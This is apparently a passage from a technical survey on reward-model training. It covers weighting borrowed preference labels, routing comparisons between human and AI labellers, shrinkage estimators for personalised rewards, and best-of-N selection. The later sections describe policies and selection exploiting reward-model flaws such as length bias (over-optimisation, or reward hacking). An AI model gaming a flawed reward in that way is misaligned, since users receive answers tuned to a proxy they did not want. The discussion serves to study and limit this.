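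If every borrowed label has the same error, weighting the labels cannot fix it. Suppose a judge chose the formatted answer in every pair. Weights cannot be negative, so they cannot turn these choices into a preference for plain text. At most, the developer could set every weight to zero, which would leave the model with whatever preference for formatting it started with. Subtracting the judge's measured error, as in the previous section, could still work.

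The theory that Driss and colleagues offer assumes this problem away. It concerns linear regression in which half the borrowed labels are correct and the other half are wrong by up to δ, in a direction that depends on an irrelevant feature. An idealised version of the method searches through every subset of a given size, less than half of the borrowed data, and keeps the one that gives the lowest error on the target examples. As the borrowed data grows, the error of this method falls to zero with as few as four target examples. Fine-tuning on the same target examples leaves a squared error of at least

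δ² / (2π(1 + n)²),

where n is the number of target examples and the weak, irrelevant features have a total variance of 1.

This floor is 0.0064δ² with four target examples but only 0.0000025δ² with 250, and in this model the actual error of fine-tuning shrinks at about the same rate. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why weighting might help when direct labels are very scarce, but the experiments used thousands. Four examples suffice in the theory because predictions on the target depend on only two coefficients. No one could search every subset of 155,577 comparisons, and Driss and colleagues say the theory does not show that their gradient method finds the best weights.

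Another of their theorems covers borrowed labels that are all correct but come from a different mix of examples. Selection can also beat fine-tuning in this case if the target examples hardly vary on one feature, but the advantage disappears if they vary on every feature as the borrowed examples do.

### How many direct labels the method needs

With 155,577 adjustable weights and a few thousand direct labels, a developer can easily fit the weights to noise. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 specialised Arena questions as the target for the full dataset, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones overfitted the target set. They therefore stopped early, using another 100 labelled pairs to choose when. Predicting weights from text reduces the number of adjustable values to 4,609, which is still more than the 3,000 target questions.

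At the crowdworker prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, those 3,100 labels would cost $4,000 to $4,800, and expert labels would cost more. This is affordable for a product or a professional field, but no individual user will answer that many questions. None of the experiments used a total budget near 50 direct labels. A developer with that few labels could still use the same idea with far fewer weights, such as one for each combination of source and task, and shrink them toward a common value.

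The researchers also have a stake in the result. All seven are affiliated with Arena, which supplied the main dataset, or with Hiddenweights, a company that automates preparing training data and is looking for early customers. Andrew Ilyas, the last author, is co-founder and chief scientist of Hiddenweights. Most of the data is public, so other groups can repeat the main tests, and a replication would be more useful than further results from the same team.

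### Sending comparisons to people or to an AI

Weighting works with existing labels, whereas routing decides beforehand which comparisons people should label and which an AI can. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) proposed learning this decision. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) describes the arrangement as spending a limited budget on human labels for selected comparisons, having an AI label the rest, and training the model on both kinds of label together. Later methods differ mainly in how they guess which comparisons the AI gets wrong.

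Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model itself. The procedure has four steps.

1. An AI labels every comparison, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels.
2. The developer sorts the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the AI's label.
3. People label some of the comparisons with the weakest agreement. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with the AI, the developer flips the label without asking anyone.
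4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with the strongest agreement, then repeats the process.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 74.7% of the time. With human labels for a selected 6% of the comparisons, the reward model reached 89.6%. Replacing 6% of the labels could directly raise accuracy by at most six percentage points, so more than half of the gain must have come from the model applying what it learned to other comparisons. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen comparisons helped only slightly.

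These accuracies are surprisingly high. Models that Le and colleagues trained on real labels from the helpfulness part of this dataset predicted only about 72% of held-out choices, so the two studies probably used different versions of the labels. The relative results are more informative. The developer included each human label four times in the training data, which gave it a weight of 4, and left out doubtful AI labels. With neither measure, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Routing thus depended on weighting, because the AI's labels otherwise outnumbered the corrections.

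The AI's error rate is a rough guide to how many comparisons people should label. If an AI mislabels a quarter of the comparisons and the developer could identify every error, people would need to label 25%. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o criticised its own labels to find the likely errors but missed some, so some mislabelled data remained when the share people labelled matched the error rate. Having people label a further 10% nearly eliminated the resulting loss of accuracy on four of six datasets. Human labels can also improve the AI's labels without replacing them. For each new comparison, *Skywork-Reward-V2* finds similar human-labelled pairs and shows them to the AI judge as examples.

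### Errors that the AI makes confidently

A router that selects comparisons by uncertainty will miss errors the AI makes confidently. If an AI judge consistently favours long answers, the reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, and the two will agree strongly on the comparisons where length misled the judge. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the strongest agreements, less than 0.1% of the data, but a sample this small would reveal only a large mismatch.

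*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method that checks the AI's confidence against human labels. People first label a random sample of comparisons, including some the AI is sure about. The developer uses this sample to calculate how high the AI's error rate could plausibly be at each level of confidence. The AI then labels only the comparisons above a confidence threshold, which is set so that, with 95% probability, at most 5% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong. If the AI is often wrong when it is confident, the threshold rises and people label more of the comparisons.

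The table shows the share of human labels this saved. The last column is the 5% limit divided by the AI's error rate, which is the share of human labels a developer who knew that rate could save by accepting AI labels at random.

| Task | AI's error rate | Human labels saved | Saved by random acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
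| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| Objects in photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o's stated confidence on the three text tasks evidently contained little information about its errors. The image classifier's confidence was far more useful. For political bias, the saving rose to 41.6% when Candès and colleagues added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained a small model to choose between the two AIs and predict their errors. A developer should therefore use labelled examples to learn where a judge fails, rather than rely on its stated confidence. That knowledge may not last, since *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a router for labelling shopping data, recommends recalibrating or retraining the router for each new pair of AI models.

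Why a model is unsure also matters. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate comparisons that are close calls from those unlike anything in the training data. They send only the unfamiliar ones to a stronger AI judge, because a better judge cannot settle a question on which people are evenly split. This routing was more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The distinction applies to human labels too. Du and colleagues found that choosing the comparisons nearest to 50–50 can be worse than choosing at random.

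*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking more reviewers to confirm a label does not help if they share a bias. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, two approvals raise the probability to 95%. But if there is an even chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve wrong labels as often as right ones, two approvals raise it to only 81%, and no number of further approvals can raise it above 82%. The remedy is to get a fresh label from someone who has not seen the first, or a final ruling from a more reliable source. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, jointly estimating whether the label was right and whether the reviewers shared a bias reduced the combined cost of errors and reviewing by about 5%, compared with estimating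 the two separately.

Routed human labels are not a random sample, so the developer cannot use them without adjustment for the correction in the previous section or for setting example weights. It is safer to first reserve part of the human labeling budget for randomly chosen comparisons, then use the rest for routed ones.

### Choosing whom to ask

When the target is a group's average view, it may sometimes be better to have an AI label a comparison even though people are available. One member's choice is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) points out that an AI's estimate is more accurate than one member's whenever its squared bias plus variance is less than the variance between members, and finds that one AI estimate was about as good as the average of three to five people. The argument does not apply when the target is one person, because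 the developer wants to know that person's own answer.

Ding and colleagues consider a budget shared among many people. An AI predicts each person's choices from a written profile, and the developer must decide whose predictions to replace with real answers. If the AI gives a choice probability p and a panel of stronger models gives an average of q, the expected squared error of the AI's prediction is

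s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

When p and q are both 0.5, s is 0.25. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, s is 0.57, so a confident prediction that the panel disagrees with takes priority over a toss-up. When the panel agrees with the AI and both p and q are 0.9, s is only 0.09, so the developer will probably never ask the person, even if all the models are wrong about them.

The method multiplies s by a weight for each person's importance and by a factor that favours people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. Simulated people supplied the "real" labels used to test it. With real labels for 20% of comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on real labels throughout. Choosing the comparisons where the AI was least certain instead recovered 40% to 49%. In a small test, 13 human raters judged which answers best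 suited a described person. They ranked the method's answers first 27% of the time, compared with 15% for random routing and 38% for full labelling.

The importance weights strongly affected who benefited. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a random tenth of the people and left out the factor that favours badly predicted people, that tenth received more than a third of the questions. The accuracy of its labels rose by 9 to 10 points on the study's scale, but average accuracy fell both across everyone and among the worst-served people.

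## Which errors the weight should minimise

The credibility weight minimises average squared error. This average can be low even when errors are large for a few unusual targets, and it does not reflect how the developer will use the scores.

### Who bears the error

A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has ten true values. Nine lie between −0.8 and 1.9, the tenth is 4, and every observation has a sampling variance of 1. Shrinking all ten observations toward zero cut the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 and improved the estimates of the first nine values, but it raised the squared error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that with N values, the James–Stein estimator can multiply the expected squared error for one of them by as much as N/4.

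Raj compared two ways of predicting PRISM raters' scores: a single line for everyone, and PEBS, which shrinks each rater's personal line toward an average one. PEBS predicted better for 1,002 raters (71.9%) and worse for 392 (28.1%). PEBS should do worse for ordinary raters, because a personal line adds little but noise for them. With six ratings per rater, the error formula for offsets puts about 42% of raters in this group, all within 6 points of the average offset. Raj instead presents the 28.1% as the usual harm that shrinkage does to unusual raters. This comparison doesn't measure that harm, because the single line is already complete shrinkage, so raters with unusual scales should gain from PEBS.

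Comparing PEBS with separate lines is a better way to measure harm from shrinkage, and PEBS did worse in that comparison for about 23% of raters. Chance in the held-out ratings explains some of these losses. By the formula, shrinkage should hurt a rater with six ratings on average only if their true offset is more than 18 points from the average offset, as it is for about 9% of raters.

PEBS pulls people with few ratings furthest toward the average because it moves each person by 1 − Z times their gap from it, and Z rises with the number of ratings. If someone really scores answers 20 points above average, PEBS will place them about 9 points too low after six ratings and less than 1 point too low after 144. A large gap after six ratings is often due to chance, so this is sensible on average. But if the people who gave few ratings come mostly from groups that the dataset underrepresents, the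 method moves a minority toward the majority. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when decisions depend on them.

### Capping the pull

Efron and Morris's remedy is the limited translation estimator. It follows the shrinkage formula but never moves an estimate more than D standard errors from the direct average. For a target above the general mean, the estimate is

max(credibility estimate, X̄ − D × σ/√n),

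and for a target below the mean it is the mirror image.

In the earlier example, the general mean was 60%, K was 23 and each group had ten labels, so the standard error is 15.2 points. With D = 1, the cap has no effect on a group that chose the concise answer eight times, because its estimate of 66% is 14 points below its direct average. For a group that chose it ten times, the formula gives 72% and the cap raises this to 85%. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, assuming the averages are normally distributed with the same noise for every group.

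| True gap from the general mean | Direct labels only | Credibility estimate | Capped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15.2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 points | 15.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 20 points | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 30 points | 15.2 | 21.4 | 18.1 |

Averaged over all groups, the cap raises the typical error from 8.3 to 9.2 points but preserves 90% of the reduction in squared error. It also keeps the typical error below about 21 points for any group, however unusual, whereas without the cap the error keeps growing with the gap.

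In the baseball data, the cap helps players whose record is truly unusual but hurts those who had bad luck. With D = 1, the forecast for Roberto Clemente rises from .294 to .334, close to the .346 he went on to hit, and the cap loses only about 10% of the total improvement. Efron and Morris also tried a tighter cap of 0.68 standard errors, which lowered the worst possible squared error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the sampling variance and kept 80% of the improvement. But Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and then hit .316. Shrinkage raised his forecast to .244, while the tighter cap held it at .218.

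A cap can also protect a single target that borrows from a single source. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares several rules for this case, scaling squared error so that the direct estimate's is 1. An empirical Bayes rule had an error of 0.47 when the source was unbiased and 1.25 at the worst bias. A capped rule with the same worst-case error had an error of 0.42 when the source was unbiased.

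The case for leaving the pull uncapped rests on Thyrion's criterion that estimates should be right on average for groups with the same record. For groups that chose the concise answer ten times out of ten, the estimate that meets this criterion is 72%, so an estimate of 85% is too high for most of them. People who did not know whether their own tastes were unusual would have good reason to prefer the uncapped formula.

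The argument against minimising the sum of squared errors is that people's tastes persist, so the same people bear the large errors each time. Someone who relies on a screen reader and needs plain text gets the wrong format in every conversation, while everyone else gains a little accuracy. The sum lets many small gains outweigh that person's loss, a problem the chapter on the James–Stein estimator calls "the tyranny of the majority".

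A cap makes sense when one large error does much more harm than several small ones. Asking the apparently unusual group more questions is often better. Ten more labels would raise the weight on its own answers from 0.30 to 0.47 and help show whether the first ten were a fluke. Outside knowledge is better still. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, so he was never exchangeable with the other players.

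### When only the order matters

Many uses of a reward model depend only on which answer scores highest. PEBS turns a shared reward r into a personal score αr + β. If answer A has a higher reward than answer B and the slope α is positive, then

(αr(A) + β) − (αr(B) + β) = α(r(A) − r(B)) > 0,

so A still wins. The same holds for every pair in a longer list, so the best answer stays the best. PEBS therefore cannot change how often the model picks the answer that a rater preferred. Raj measured this accuracy at 0.6834 both with the average line and with the shrunken ones. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the result.

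The probabilities improved, with the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs falling by 5.7% on average. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters account for the gain. The raters' slopes are a more likely cause than the unusual offsets Raj credits, because offsets cancel when one rater compares two answers.

Shrinking the estimate of a person's tastes can change which answer wins, unlike shrinking the estimate of how they use the rating scale. For a single preference, the credibility weight is still close to optimal. If the true rate is equally likely to lie above or below the estimate, an estimate above 50% means that the target probably prefers the concise answer, so following it gives the fewest wrong winners. The wrong winners that remain also fall on unusual groups. If a group's true rate of choosing the concise answer is 40%, then with ten labels and K = 23 the estimate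 falls below 50% only when the group chooses that answer at most twice, which happens 17% of the time. A simple majority of the ten labels would identify the group's preference 63% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

The size of the scores matters again when a developer combines them across people. If one person scores A 20 points above B and three others score B 5 points above A, the average favours A. Size also matters when a developer uses a fixed threshold, for example to send every answer that scores below 50 to a human reviewer.

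Scores also need the right scale in reinforcement learning, because two reward models that rank answers identically can train different policies. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original language model (this β is unrelated to the offset). *Reward Bias Substitution* explains that the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1 and two answers that were equally likely at first, a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

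### What selection does to a shared bias

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developer returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a larger N makes a strong answer more likely but also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's flaws.

Squared error is a poor guide to which errors matter here. An error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount cannot change the winner, as Arbuzov (2026) points out about leaderboards in *Decision System Engineering*, but a bias toward length can.

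Suppose answers vary independently in correctness and length, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's true reward is correctness − 0.5 × length. All the borrowed data favours length, so a model trained on it scores answers as correctness + 0.5 × length. Its error on each answer equals the answer's length, so its mean squared error is 1. A second model, trained on a few direct labels, is unbiased, but its sampling error also has a variance of 1 across answers. That error is spread over many features and is almost unrelated to the true reward. The table shows the average true reward of the chosen answer, where a random answer would average 0.

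| Model | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.15 | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| Direct labels only | 0.86 | 1.47 | 1.95 |
| Borrowed data only | 0.69 | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 1.58 | 2.10 |

The direct and borrowed models have the same squared error, but at N = 64 the borrowed model loses 1.05 points relative to a perfect model, while the direct model loses 0.67. The borrowed model loses more because it selects answers about one standard deviation longer than average, whereas a perfect model would select answers about one standard deviation shorter than average.

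This does argue for more weight on direct labels, but only slightly more. Let c be the target's penalty on length, g the bonus in the borrowed data, b = c + g the bias, and V the variance of the direct model's error. The direct weight with the lowest squared error is b²/(b² + V). For normally distributed scores, the chosen answer's expected true reward is proportional to the covariance between score and true reward divided by the standard deviation of the score. Maximising this gives a direct weight of

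b² / (b² + (1 − cg)V).

In the example, the best weight rises from 0.50 to 0.57, which improves the chosen answer by less than half a percent. The number of candidates, N, does not appear in the formula because increasing it multiplies the gain from every mixture by the same factor. If the target does not depend on length, c is zero and the two weights are identical.

Leaving the bias out of the calculation causes a much larger loss. If the borrowed sources agree closely, the credibility formula might give the direct labels a weight of only 0.1. The chosen answer at N = 64 would then be worth 1.73 instead of 2.10. Selection mostly increases the loss from a badly wrong weight, and it is a weak reason to accept much more variance than the squared-error formula allows.

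In this example, more candidates always help as long as the score is positively related to the true reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this holds for any normally distributed error that is independent of the true reward. But if extreme errors are common enough, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. It can become worse than random if the errors are largest on bad answers.

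Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using each model to choose among up to 32 candidates. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers lowered correctness by 17 points compared with choosing at random. Such failures were rare, but tests of correctness would not show whether answers had become longer than users like.

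Ordinary test comparisons can easily miss a problem among the highest-scoring answers. With best-of-64 sampling, almost half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A developer should therefore use some direct labels to compare high-scoring answers with each other.

Overrating bad answers also does more harm than underrating good ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a reward model that either accepts or rejects each answer. If 30% of answers are good, and the model accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then 77% of accepted answers are good. Drawing more candidates cannot improve that share. Halving the rate of wrong acceptances raises it to 87%, while halving the rate of wrong rejections raises it only to 79%. Drawing more candidates does make the model more likely to accept at least one answer, which partly makes up for wrong rejections.

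### Training a policy against the reward model

Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model further than best-of-N, because the language model in training, called the policy, can learn to write answers it would almost never have written before. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The divergence is zero if the probabilities of its answers haven't changed. For best-of-N, the usual value is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 at N = 64.

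In the standard study of this process, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect.

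Aouad and colleagues supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the expected gain is at most

s × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where s is the standard deviation of true rewards, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit.

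They then trained small reward models on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the best gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of M. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

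The labels in this experiment came from the gold model itself, so they had none of the bias that borrowed data can carry. When most of the data is borrowed, a cautious developer should replace M with the effective number of labels. If 50 direct labels and 100,000 biased ones are together worth 74 direct labels, the developer should optimise only as hard as 74 direct labels would justify.

Raj tested PEBS in policy training on PRISM, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and a Skywork reward model. With the uncorrected scores, the reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0. With the PEBS scores it did not collapse, and the gap in judge reward was 2.16, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This is encouraging, but the personal lines may not have caused it. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty β, so PEBS may have helped by making the rewards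 smaller. Training on the uncorrected scores with a stronger penalty would help settle this.

In another experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the PEBS-corrected reward and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But a correction with a positive slope cannot change which of two answers scores higher for the same rater, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward model might have worked just as well.

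Removing the length bias from the borrowed data may not be enough either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made a small Llama model's answers shorter. The model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen when the researchers trained it without the penalty. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, and recommends checking the answers that the optimised policy produces.

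A developer can choose the credibility weight in the same way, by training reward models with two or three different weights, selecting the best of N answers with each, and asking the target which selections it prefers. This test includes the effect of selection, which squared error leaves out, but it uses up scarce direct labels. With 20 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 11 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large mistake.
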